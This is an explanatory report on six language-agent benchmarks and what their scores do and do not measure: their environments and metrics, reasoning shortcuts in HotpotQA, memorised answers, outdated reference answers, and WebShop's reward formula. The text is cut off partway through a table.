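# What six language-agent benchmarks measure, and what they miss about memory, self-evaluation and work with people

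## What an agent benchmark is and how these six came into use

An agent, in this report, is a language model that takes actions in a loop, reading the result of each before choosing the next. An agent benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a rule for scoring each attempt. Because every agent faces the same tasks under the same rule, researchers can compare their scores.

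Six benchmarks recur in this line of research. TriviaQA (2017) and HotpotQA (2018) are collections of factual questions that were not originally designed to test agents. ALFWorld (2020) simulates a household in text, where the agent does chores such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. ScienceWorld (2022) is also a text simulation, with experiments from the elementary-school science curriculum. In WebShop (2022) the agent buys a product from an imitation online shop, and in Mind2Web (2023) it works through everyday tasks on saved copies of real websites.

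### The agent loop

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) opens with Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition of an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda". Benchmarks keep the rest of this definition but replace the agent's own agenda with a written instruction, and they test whether the agent carries it out.

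At each step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a description of a room, a web page or a few sentences from an encyclopedia, and picks an action aₜ. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write this choice as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), the probability of each action given the context cₜ. The context contains all observations and actions so far: cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). With a language model, the context is the text in the model's input. The model writes the next action as more text, a program executes it and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps.

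Researchers in reinforcement learning call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state, each action moves it to another state, and a reward measures how good the outcome is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of the state.

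*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example with all of these pieces. The agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, then put it in the blue box if it does and the green box if it does not. It starts in a random room, walks to the kitchen and picks up the fork. It carries the fork to the workshop, where the description lists a battery, some wires, a switch and a red light bulb, and wires the fork into a circuit with the bulb. It examines the bulb, reads that it is on, and moves the fork to the blue box, which brings the score to the maximum of 1.0. Whether the fork conducts is part of the state from the beginning, but no observation reveals it until the bulb lights up. A language model could guess the answer from the word "metal", but Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether it could run the experiment.

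One such attempt, from the instruction to the final action, is an episode, and the recorded sequence of its observations and actions is a trajectory. The most common score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completed the whole task. This measure is harsh for long tasks because one mistake can fail the whole task. If an agent gets each step of a seven-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake fails the task, it will finish fewer than half of its tasks (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). ScienceWorld and WebShop therefore also give partial credit, but pass-or-fail scoring is still the norm elsewhere. In *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed benchmarks for agent skills (reusable packages of know-how that an agent can load) and found that their metrics were mostly binary.

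When an episode ends, the environment resets and a plain agent begins the next one with an empty context. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists "long-term memory" among its challenges, but there the term means remembering one product while looking at another, within the single purchase that makes up an episode.

### Fixed datasets and interactive environments

The six benchmarks differ most in their environments. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mind2Web are fixed datasets that stay the same whatever the system under test does. ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop are programs that compute a response to each action.

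*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 question-answer pairs from trivia and quiz-league websites, along with web pages and Wikipedia articles, gathered later, that contain the answers. A system receives a question with its documents and returns a short string. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 questions written by crowd workers. Most are multi-hop, meaning the answer needs facts from two or more documents. In one version of the test, the system reads ten paragraphs, two of which contain the needed facts, and answers the question. In the other, it must first find the right paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

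Mind2Web is harder to classify because it looks interactive but evaluates agents offline. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded crowd workers carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and saved every page along the way. The agent sees a saved page and predicts the next click, text entry or menu selection. At each step, the test supplies the correct history of earlier actions, whatever the agent chose before. An agent that makes a wrong click fails that step and the whole task, but never has to deal with the page the click would have opened. A Mind2Web task is therefore closer to a series of separate exam questions than to a full episode. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also mark a good answer wrong. If a website offers two routes to the same result, an agent fails if it takes the one the crowd worker didn't.

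In an interactive environment, an agent has to recover from its own mistakes. When an ALFWorld agent issues a command that cannot work, the game replies "Nothing happens" and the agent has to try something else. A WebShop agent that opens the wrong product has to navigate back. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this matters for training by comparing two versions of the same small text agent. One learned by playing the games under the guidance of a rule-based expert, and the other learned from recorded demonstrations by that expert. In rooms that were new to them, the first completed 22% of a mixed set of tasks and the second completed 9%. The result concerns learning rather than testing, but it suggests that recorded trajectories leave out something agents need, mainly practice at getting unstuck.

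Few of the designers had today's agents in mind. TriviaQA and HotpotQA were tests for reading-comprehension systems. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld so that an agent could learn household tasks in text before trying them in a simulated 3D house. ScienceWorld and WebShop come closer because both papers tested language models, but those models were trained on demonstrations of the task or combined with reinforcement learning. Only Mind2Web began as a dataset for agents built on general-purpose large language models, and Deng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it from the start.

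### How ReAct made HotpotQA an agent task

In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues turned HotpotQA from a reading test into an agent test by changing the set-up. Their method, named for "reasoning" and "acting", has a language model alternate between the two. Formally, they expand an environment's action set A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is a "thought", such as a plan, a note on what a passage says or an idea for the next search. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, where it can guide the next action. For their main experiments, they used Google's PaLM-540B without retraining it. They put six hand-written trajectories for HotpotQA questions in its prompt and let it continue in the same style.

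For HotpotQA they withheld the supporting paragraphs, so that the model received only the question. In their place it got three actions on Wikipedia:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that name or, if there is none, five similar page names.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` submits the answer and ends the episode.

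Yao and colleagues made these tools weak on purpose, to force the model to work out in words what to look up next. Search engines of the time could already find relevant passages much more reliably. One HotpotQA question, for example, asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group released the album "Apple". An agent could search for Mother Love Bone, read that its singer Andrew Wood died days before the album was due, then search for Wood and find the band Malfunkshun. The original version of the task instead gives the system ten paragraphs, including the two it needs.

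Yao and colleagues kept HotpotQA's exact match score, the share of answers identical to the reference after minor normalisation, but dropped its separate score for picking out the right supporting sentences. The name HotpotQA covers at least three tasks: answering from ten given paragraphs, answering from the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, and answering with tools, given only the question. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which task produced it.

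Yao and colleagues ran the same method on 134 ALFWorld games and 500 WebShop instructions, where it beat agents trained on far more examples. Only the actions and the example trajectories changed from test to test. The paper applied one method to question answering, household tasks and shopping, and it came with the prompts and with code for a GPT-3 version, so anyone with a new agent method could rerun the same tests. That probably did a good deal to make the three a common set, though the paper's influence is hard to separate from the convenience of cheap tests that run without people.

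### The six side by side

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Actions | Scoring rule | Does the world respond? | Can the agent consult a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | Answer a trivia question | 95,956 questions | None; the system returns an answer | Exact match and F1 (word overlap with the reference), with Wikipedia's alternative names accepted | No | No |
| HotpotQA (2018) | Answer a question that needs several documents | 112,779 questions | None originally; search, lookup and finish in the ReAct version | Exact match and F1, for answers and for supporting sentences | No; in the ReAct version the Wikipedia tool returns text | No |
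| ALFWorld (2020) | Do a household chore | 3,553 training games, 134 test games in unfamiliar rooms | Text commands such as go to, open, take, put, clean, heat | Success rate | Yes | No |
| ScienceWorld (2022) | Carry out a science experiment | 30 tasks in 7,200 variations | 25 kinds of text command | Score from 0 to 1, with credit for subgoals | Yes | No |
| WebShop (2022) | Buy a product that fits a description | 12,087 instructions, 1.18 million products | Search, or choose a button | Average share of requirements met, adjusted for product type; success rate | Yes | No |
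| Mind2Web (2023) | Complete a task on a real website | 2,350 tasks on 137 websites | Click, type, select | Share of correct steps; share of tasks with every step correct | No; saved pages | No |

### Still in use in 2026

At least three of the six benchmarks were still in use in 2026. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ran ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TriviaQA and three other tests on models that included GPT-6 Luna. *AI Meets Brain*, a December 2025 survey of agent memory, lists WebShop among the benchmarks for web agents.

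Results reported under a benchmark's original name may come from different test conditions. Jiang and colleagues were testing a memory system, so they let the agent store its experience of finished tasks and use it in later ones, which the original benchmarks do not provide for. GPT-6 Luna completed between 68% and 72% of the 134 ALFWorld games without that store, depending on the software framework around it, and between 90% and 96% with it. The small agent from 2020 completed 22% of the same number of unfamiliar games, or 37% when it could try alternative wordings after a failed command. For ScienceWorld, Jiang and colleagues used 100 tasks and stopped each episode after 30 steps, where Wang and colleagues had allowed 100 steps.

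TriviaQA changed even more. In the runs with GPT-4.1-mini and no memory, the model's input averaged fewer than 60 tokens (word pieces) per question. A typical TriviaQA evidence document is almost 2,900 words long, so the input cannot have included one. The model must have answered from its training, which makes this a test of recall, with no searching and very little acting.

The table also shows that three abilities hardly figure in any of the six benchmarks. The first is long-term memory, which is information that an agent keeps from one episode or session and uses in a later one. None of the six requires it, whereas newer tests such as MemoryArena, which *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes, make later tasks depend on earlier sessions. The second is self-evaluation, the agent's own estimate of whether its answer, step or finished task is right. None of the six scores it. Joshi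 and colleagues left to future work the question of when a system should decline to answer, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) still finds only a few memory benchmarks that reward declining when the evidence is missing. The third is interaction with the person being served, which means asking when a request leaves something out, and warning, confirming or offering help unprompted. In all six, the person states the goal once and takes no further part, a limitation that Deng and colleagues themselves pointed out in Mind2Web.

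## Question answering in TriviaQA and HotpotQA

A system can answer a factual question correctly by recalling a fact, finding it in a text or combining several facts. "Which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?", from TriviaQA, needs one fact, which a language model may recall from training or find in a document. "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", which Yang and colleagues use to explain HotpotQA, needs two facts, the singer's identity (Thom Yorke) and his birth date. But a model that has often seen that date near the name Radiohead may simply recall it, and its answer would look the same. To tell which ability a score reflects, readers need to know what material the system was given and how people wrote the questions.

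### TriviaQA: questions first, documents later

Trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions for other people, with no particular document in mind. Joshi and colleagues collected the questions from 14 websites. To find evidence, they searched Bing for each question, dropped quiz sites from the results and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also took the Wikipedia articles on people, places and things that an automatic tool recognised in the question. They kept only the documents that contained the answer as a string of text, about six per question.

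The procedure uses a form of distant supervision: it assumes that a document containing the answer string also supports the answer. This assumption can fail. For example, one question asks which 1961 film the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War inspired. A page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* only as a 1961 adventure film by J. Lee Thompson contains the right string but doesn't connect the film to the campaign. To measure how often this happens, Joshi and colleagues had a person answer 986 questions from the Wikipedia articles and 1,345 from the web pages, and abstain when the necessary facts were missing. The documents supported the answer for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions.

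The human score in the paper comes from the same exercise. On the Wikipedia questions, the strongest system that Joshi and colleagues tested, a neural network called BiDAF, exactly matched the correct answer 40% of the time, compared with 80% for the human. The human score mostly reflects how often the documents contained enough evidence, because the annotator had to abstain when they didn't. A person free to search further would presumably have done better. Missing evidence explains little of BiDAF's weakness, because the system scored only 45% on the questions that the annotator had answered correctly. It read just the first 800 words of each document, and it often failed when the document's wording differed from the question's.

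TriviaQA mainly tests whether a system can find a fact in text when the documents are provided, and tests recall when they are not. Joshi and colleagues found that 40% of the Wikipedia questions they sampled drew on more than one sentence, so answering them involves some combining of information. Yang and colleagues objected that a system can answer most TriviaQA questions by matching them with a few nearby sentences in one paragraph. Both can be true because the sentences a question draws on may be next to each other.

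### HotpotQA: pairs of linked paragraphs

Yang and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could answer only by using two paragraphs together. Crowd workers found it hard to write such questions about arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so they used Wikipedia's links to find related ones. They built a directed graph with an edge (a, b) wherever the opening paragraph of article a links to article b, and drew pairs of paragraphs from these edges. They restricted b to a hand-picked set of pages because workers struggle with technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol, and because so many articles link to a country's page that an article and the country it links to may have little in common.

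From such a pair, a worker wrote a bridge question. It leaves out the bridge entity, which connects the two paragraphs, and the reader has to identify it. In the Radiohead example, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. For about a quarter of the questions, the worker instead saw two articles from the same list, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and wrote a comparison question. One example is "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" In both cases, the worker also marked the supporting facts, the sentences that determine the answer.

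In the Mother Love Bone question, the bridge entity is the singer Andrew Wood. A paragraph about the band mentions his death, and a paragraph about *Return to Olympus*, Malfunkshun's only album, mentions his earlier role in that group. The worker marked five of the eight sentences as supporting facts.

This example is also weak because a reader can guess the answer from the paragraph about *Return to Olympus* alone. That paragraph mentions that Malfunkshun's singer was later in Mother Love Bone and had died.

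In the distractor setting, the system is given ten paragraphs, eight of which are distractors that Yang and colleagues chose from Wikipedia for their word overlap with the question. In the full-wiki setting, it must search all the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. The 2018 baseline model scored 59.0 answer F1 in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting. Crowd workers scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Nearly all of the baseline's drop came from bridge questions, on which its score fell from 59.1 to 30.4, compared with a fall from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. Comparison questions usually name both things to look up, but bridge questions leave one out.

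### Exact match, F1 and joint F1

Both benchmarks score a short answer against a reference answer. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two are identical after normalising case, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

- Precision: P = shared words / words in the system's answer
- Recall: R = shared words / words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

HotpotQA applies the same formulas to the supporting facts, counting sentences instead of words. Joint F1 multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before combining them:

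- P(joint) = P(answer) × P(support)
- R(joint) = R(answer) × R(support)
- Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Suppose the reference answer is "Napoleonic Wars" and the system answers "Napoleonic". Its one word is correct, so precision is 1, but the reference has two words, so recall is 0.5. EM is 0 and answer F1 is 0.67. Suppose the system also lists five sentences as support, including all four reference sentences. Support precision is then 0.8, recall is 1 and support F1 is 0.89. The joint precision is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the joint recall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so joint F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. In 2018 the baseline had a joint F1 of 41.4 in the distractor setting and 17.9 in the full-wiki setting, compared with 82.6 for crowd workers.

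Yang and colleagues introduced the joint score to check whether a system could explain its answers. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) questions whether it does. A system that answers correctly but lists only one of two supporting sentences gets half credit for its explanation, even if the sentence it left out is the one containing the answer. A user then has no way to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, the system gets no credit for listing the sentences it relied on, although they could help the user spot the mistake.

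Schuff and colleagues asked 40 people to judge whether answers to 25 HotpotQA questions were right, showing each person the answers and explanations from one of three systems or from the reference annotations. The ranking of the three systems by joint F1 was the exact reverse of their ranking by how often people judged correctly. Three systems are too few to establish a general relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat joint F1 as a measure of how useful an explanation is. Agent studies mostly avoid the problem by reporting only answer scores, as ReAct did, but this leaves out the one part of HotpotQA's scoring that measures how a system reached its answer.

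### Can a system answer without combining facts?

HotpotQA is known as a test of multi-hop reasoning, so its questions should need two paragraphs to answer. Yang and colleagues tried to ensure this by moving questions into the training set if they came from workers who mostly wrote single-paragraph questions, or if the team's own model answered them confidently. They inspected 100 of the remaining development and test questions and judged that 6% needed only one paragraph.

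Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, got a very different figure. They trained a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately and so cannot combine them. For each paragraph, it gives an answer and a "no answer here" score, and its final answer is the one from the paragraph with the lowest such score. It still scored 67.1 F1 in the distractor setting, where the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8.

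One of their examples asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. A system is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the answer there without reading about the reserve. Matching the type of answer works surprisingly well. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52.1 F1.

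People can take the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing, and the students scored 82.1 F1. Another group who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 did need both paragraphs. One asks for the city of the university where a certain psychologist taught, and the distractors mention several other universities.
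- 35 had weak distractors. One asks which government post an actress held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any.
- 26 contained more clues than a reader needs. One describes the founder of a company at length, although the company had only one founder.
- 8 were simple questions to begin with, such as "When was Poison's album 'Shut Up, Make Love' released?"
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

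The gap between 6% and 69% comes largely from different definitions of needing a paragraph. Yang and colleagues asked what reasoning the question calls for, while Min and colleagues asked whether a reader could pick out the right answer from the text provided. The second criterion matters more for interpreting a score, because a system gets credit for the right answer however it finds it.

Comparison questions need both paragraphs more often than bridge questions do. By Min and colleagues' rules, 45% of comparison questions need both and another 36% may. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on either group. Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set. Combined with the estimate for bridge questions, these figures imply that around a third of HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs in the distractor setting, though the bridge estimate comes from a sample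 of only 100.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a more restricted model. The model scored each sentence separately and had to choose one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice, and on 88.0% of questions in SQuAD, a dataset that rarely needs more than one sentence. For example, one HotpotQA question is about the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. The sentence with the answer (Delhi) shares so many words with the question that a system can find it without learning how the family and the company are connected. Chen and Durrett note that the 57.2% may overstate the model's success, because a sentence can contain several plausible answers and the model did not have to choose between them.

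They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%, and a model that also saw the text scored 70.0%. A multiple-choice version of HotpotQA therefore barely tests reading, let alone combining information.

### Do systems actually take the shortcuts?

A single-paragraph model's score shows that shortcuts exist, but a normal model with the same score might still be reasoning properly. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested this by blocking the shortcuts, which they found in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what honour the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel received in a 1992 vote. A system can find the answer by looking for the organisation and the year, without working out who the father is. To make a decoy, they copied the paragraph with the answer, changed "World's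 Best Goalkeeper" to "World's Best Defender" and swapped in unrelated names. The decoy fits the shortcut but not the full question, so a system that identifies the father should ignore it.

With such decoys among the ten paragraphs, a strong baseline fell from 42.3 to 26.7 EM. In the Schmeichel example it answered "IFFHS World's Best Defender", which is wrong but would still score 0.57 F1 for the words it shares with the reference. After training on decoys, the baseline recovered to 37.7 EM. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model similarly recovered from 46.8 to 60.1 F1 when they retrained it on harder distractors. Since that model cannot combine paragraphs, better performance after retraining does not prove that a system has learned to combine them.

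Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split multi-hop HotpotQA questions into their two steps to test whether models could also answer each step. Several leading models answered the full question correctly but failed on many of the separate steps, which suggests that they had not solved the steps in order.

The most direct measurement comes from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, in which a model uses two facts without connecting them. Let C be the ten paragraphs, and f₁ and f₂ the two that support the answer. The test has three steps:

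1. Remove f₂ from C and record the model's answer a₁ and its confidence s(a₁).
2. Put f₂ back, remove f₁, and record a₂ and s(a₂).
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence. If it matches the reference, the model can get the question right without ever seeing the two facts together.

XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 answer F1 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 of those points to combining facts, roughly the same as for the much simpler 2018 baseline. By this measure, almost all the progress between the two models came from better use of shortcuts. They checked the test on a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and it correctly classified nearly all of that model's score as disconnected reasoning.

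Trivedi and colleagues also note that a model may know the missing fact from training, connect it to the remaining paragraph and answer correctly, which the test would wrongly count as disconnected reasoning. This limitation matters more for today's models than it did for XLNet, because a language model that knows most of Wikipedia could fail the test on nearly every question while reasoning well.

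### Harder versions and newer models

Trivedi and colleagues responded to these findings by adding a task to HotpotQA. The system must also indicate whether the paragraphs it has are sufficient, and it scores zero on a question if it is wrong about any variant with a paragraph missing. This reduced the answer score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) kept the same questions but changed the training, which reduced disconnected reasoning while keeping scores on the original development set high.

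Others built new datasets. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) tested its questions with a single-paragraph BERT model, which scored 8.7 F1 points lower on them than on HotpotQA. *MuSiQue* (2021) starts from single-step questions and joins two of them if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. From the many combinations, it selects those that require a system to connect the steps.

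The full-wiki setting, a seemingly simpler solution, still leaves many shortcuts open, even though Wikipedia as a whole contains many animals and many actresses. Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored only about 38 F1 there, compared with 48.9 for the best system, but they traced much of the difficulty to search. Their model scored 39.1 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.1 when they added the two correct paragraphs, although it still could not combine information from different paragraphs.

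All of these results concern models trained on HotpotQA itself, which could therefore learn the dataset's quirks. General-purpose language models usually get no such training. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) examined whether these models also take shortcuts. Decoys based on misleading word overlap had little effect on them, so the researchers wrote more elaborate ones.

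One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. Bhuiya and colleagues changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two fake paragraphs to fit the changed wording. In one, the team plays a playoff game at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other that arena holds 4,500 people. A careful reader can still tell that the question is about home games. Human participants had no difficulty with such paragraphs, but the models' F1 fell by up to 45% relative to their normal score, and GPT-4 was among those affected.

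This failure differs from the one Min and colleagues described. A model that answers "4,500" has combined two paragraphs, but the wrong two, because it overlooked a condition in the question. The study therefore gives some evidence that language models can follow a chain of facts, and that in 2024 they did so carelessly. It covers models up to GPT-4, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

### Answering from memory and answering by search

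An agent in the ReAct version of HotpotQA receives no paragraphs, so it cannot find the answer by picking out the only animal among ten paragraphs. The 35 of Min and colleagues' 100 bridge questions that have weak distractors may then need both steps, which would raise the number of multi-hop questions to 62. But a language model also has its own knowledge, which gives it another way to reach the answer.

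In 2022 Yao and colleagues measured how far that route goes. They ran the same model, PaLM-540B, on HotpotQA with and without the Wikipedia tool:

| Set-up | Searches Wikipedia? | Reasons in words? | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 28.7 |
| Reasoning only | No | Yes | 29.4 |
| Actions only | Yes | No | 25.7 |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | 27.4 |
| Majority vote over 21 reasoning attempts | No | Yes | 33.4 |
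| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | Yes | Yes | 35.1 |

Reasoning without search and answering directly from memory both scored slightly higher than ReAct's 27.4. That score therefore doesn't measure the share of questions the agent could research successfully, since the model could have got about as many right with no research. The best result came from letting ReAct search for up to seven steps and falling back on the majority vote if it had not finished. All of these scores were far below the 67.5 of the best system trained on HotpotQA.

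To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and the reasoning-only method. They found differences that the final scores don't show. The reasoning-only method, which couldn't search, invented facts or thoughts in 56% of its failures. ReAct did so in none, but 47% of its failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which it repeated the same thoughts and actions, and in another 23% the search returned nothing useful. Even when its answers were correct, the reasoning-only method had relied on something invented in 14% of cases, compared with 6% for ReAct.

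Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful trajectories. After this training, a 62-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat every prompted method on the 540-billion-parameter model. Training the small models to answer without search helped much less. They argue that a model trained on answers memorises facts, whereas one trained on searches learns a skill it can use on other questions.

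A model can reach a right answer from memory in more than one way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) examines whether models can recall two facts and combine them without writing out the steps. One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that Johansson was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in the United States, or it could answer "the United States" because the country's name often appears near hers in its training text. The researchers therefore excluded questions that a model could answer by guessing from such associations. HotpotQA has no such filter because its designers were not thinking of systems that answer from memory.

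A model may also have seen the test question itself during training. The TriviaQA questions were on public quiz websites before the benchmark existed. Joshi and colleagues kept those sites out of the evidence documents, but a company that trains a model on much of the web may well include them. Yang and colleagues kept the answers to HotpotQA's test questions private, but the development questions and answers are public, and researchers often test models on those instead. Bhuiya and colleagues warn that if benchmark data leaked into training, researchers could not safely assume that a language model hasn't seen the questions before.

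Memorized answers are a particular problem for TriviaQA without documents. The test should measure knowledge of facts, such as a film's release in 1961, but remembering a line from a quiz site earns the same score. New questions about equally well-known facts would help separate the two.

A no-search baseline at least separates what a model remembers from what it finds by searching, and some recent papers include one. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 HotpotQA development questions with the question alone, with retrieved passages, and with a method that adds a network of facts extracted from the documents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Mixtral, all well behind the leading models of 2026, so a recent HotpotQA result may not describe current systems.

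Search tools have changed as well. In *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), agents can read the full text of a Wikipedia article, whereas ReAct got five sentences at a time. The program in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) goes further and fixes the plan in advance. At the start of each episode, a language model splits the question into two sub-questions, and the agent answers them in order, using the first answer to search for the second. This suits HotpotQA questions, but the designers build in the knowledge that there will be two steps, which an agent with a general-purpose prompt has to discover. If the program scores higher than such an agent, part of the difference may come from the plan rather than from the agent's ability to decide what to look up.

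### When the reference answer is the problem

Yao and colleagues also found a problem with the scoring when they read the trajectories. In 29% of ReAct's failures, and 28% of the failures without search, the model had given a right answer that did not match the reference precisely. ReAct failed on 72.6% of the questions, and 29% of that is about 21 points. If these samples are representative, its share of right answers would be around 48% instead of 27%. For reasoning without search, the same calculation gives about 49% instead of 29%. Reasoning without search would still score slightly higher, but the model would have failed on about half the questions rather than nearly three quarters. Because the samples contain only 50 failures per method, the correction could be off by several points in either direction.

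TriviaQA is more lenient. About 93% of its answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these it accepts any alternative name that Wikipedia lists. Some good answers are still marked wrong. Joshi and colleagues checked 100 of BiDAF's errors and found that 3 were valid answers missing from the answer key, 3 had a wrong reference answer and 12 were partly right.

Other reference answers were once right but are now out of date. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that has since expanded. In Yao and colleagues' example, ReAct looked the hotel up and found the new figure, while the three other methods gave wrong answers. Exact match counts all four as failures. An agent with live access to Wikipedia can therefore lose points for giving the current answer, and this will happen more often as the 2017 copy of Wikipedia behind HotpotQA ages.

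Such errors mattered little when BiDAF scored 40%, but they matter more for high-scoring systems, because a few ambiguous or outdated answers in every hundred can change a score by more than the gap between two systems. A lead of one or two points may then mean only that the leading system words its answers more like the crowd workers did.

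## Online shopping in WebShop

A purchase can be partly right, unlike a HotpotQA answer, which is either right or wrong apart from differences in wording. Someone who asks for waterproof black-and-blue sneakers and gets waterproof red ones has some of what they wanted, and several different shoes might have met the request in full. WebShop therefore uses a program to score each purchase from 0 to 1, without human feedback.

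### The simulated shop

Yao and colleagues stocked the shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon, in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. They kept the sellers' own titles, descriptions and options, so the text is as untidy as on the real site. The shop has four types of page:

- The search page has a search box.
- A results page lists ten products. Each search returns up to 50 products, spread over five pages.
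- An item page shows one product with its price, its options (such as size and colour) and a button for buying it.
- An item-detail page gives more information, such as the full description.

The agent types a query on the search page, for example `search[red shoes]`, and clicks buttons on the other pages, for example `choose[Size 9]`. It can go back, compare products and search again. Buying a product ends the episode.

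The search engine uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks products by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not recognise synonyms. When Yao and colleagues entered whole instructions as queries, the product the writer had in mind was among the first ten results about a third of the time, and more than half of the time it was not among the 50 results. A good shopper therefore rewords the query, and human participants were told in their guidelines to "hack the search engine a little bit". One person who wanted blackout shades "66 inches in width" and height did better after searching for "66 x 66", because listings often abbreviate measurements.

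### From a product to an instruction

For each of the 12,087 instructions, a crowd worker saw a target product's title, category, attributes and options, and wrote a request that should lead a shopping assistant to that product. The worker had to include at least one attribute and one option, could paraphrase them, and was not supposed to copy the title. Each instruction also has a price limit above the target's price.

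The attributes are short phrases that describe a product, such as "dry skin" for a cream that suits it. To find them, Yao and colleagues scored the two-word phrases in each category's titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, which favours phrases that are common in one text but rare in the rest. They read the top 200 phrases for each category and removed those that were meaningless ("oz ml") or unspecific ("hair color"). This left 670 attributes in total, and each product has about three.

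The agent never sees these attributes and has to work from the product's text. The instruction for the sneakers, for instance, describes a black-and-blue pair that is "good in rain weather", has "puffy soles" and costs less than 90 dollars. The hidden attributes are "waterproof" and "soft sole".

### The reward

When the agent buys a product, the program calculates the reward *r*:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

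- U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options in the instruction, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchase. The first two terms on top count how many of the requested ones the purchase has.
- 1[y_price ≤ u_price] is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not.
- The bottom line is the number of requirements, with the price limit as the final 1.
- r_type is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the nouns in the product's title match those in the target's title and on whether the two products share an Amazon category.

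Without r_type, an agent could earn a high reward for choosing the wrong kind of product. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two.

The sneaker instruction has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the bottom line is 4. Some possible purchases would score as follows:

| Purchase | r_type | Requirements met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
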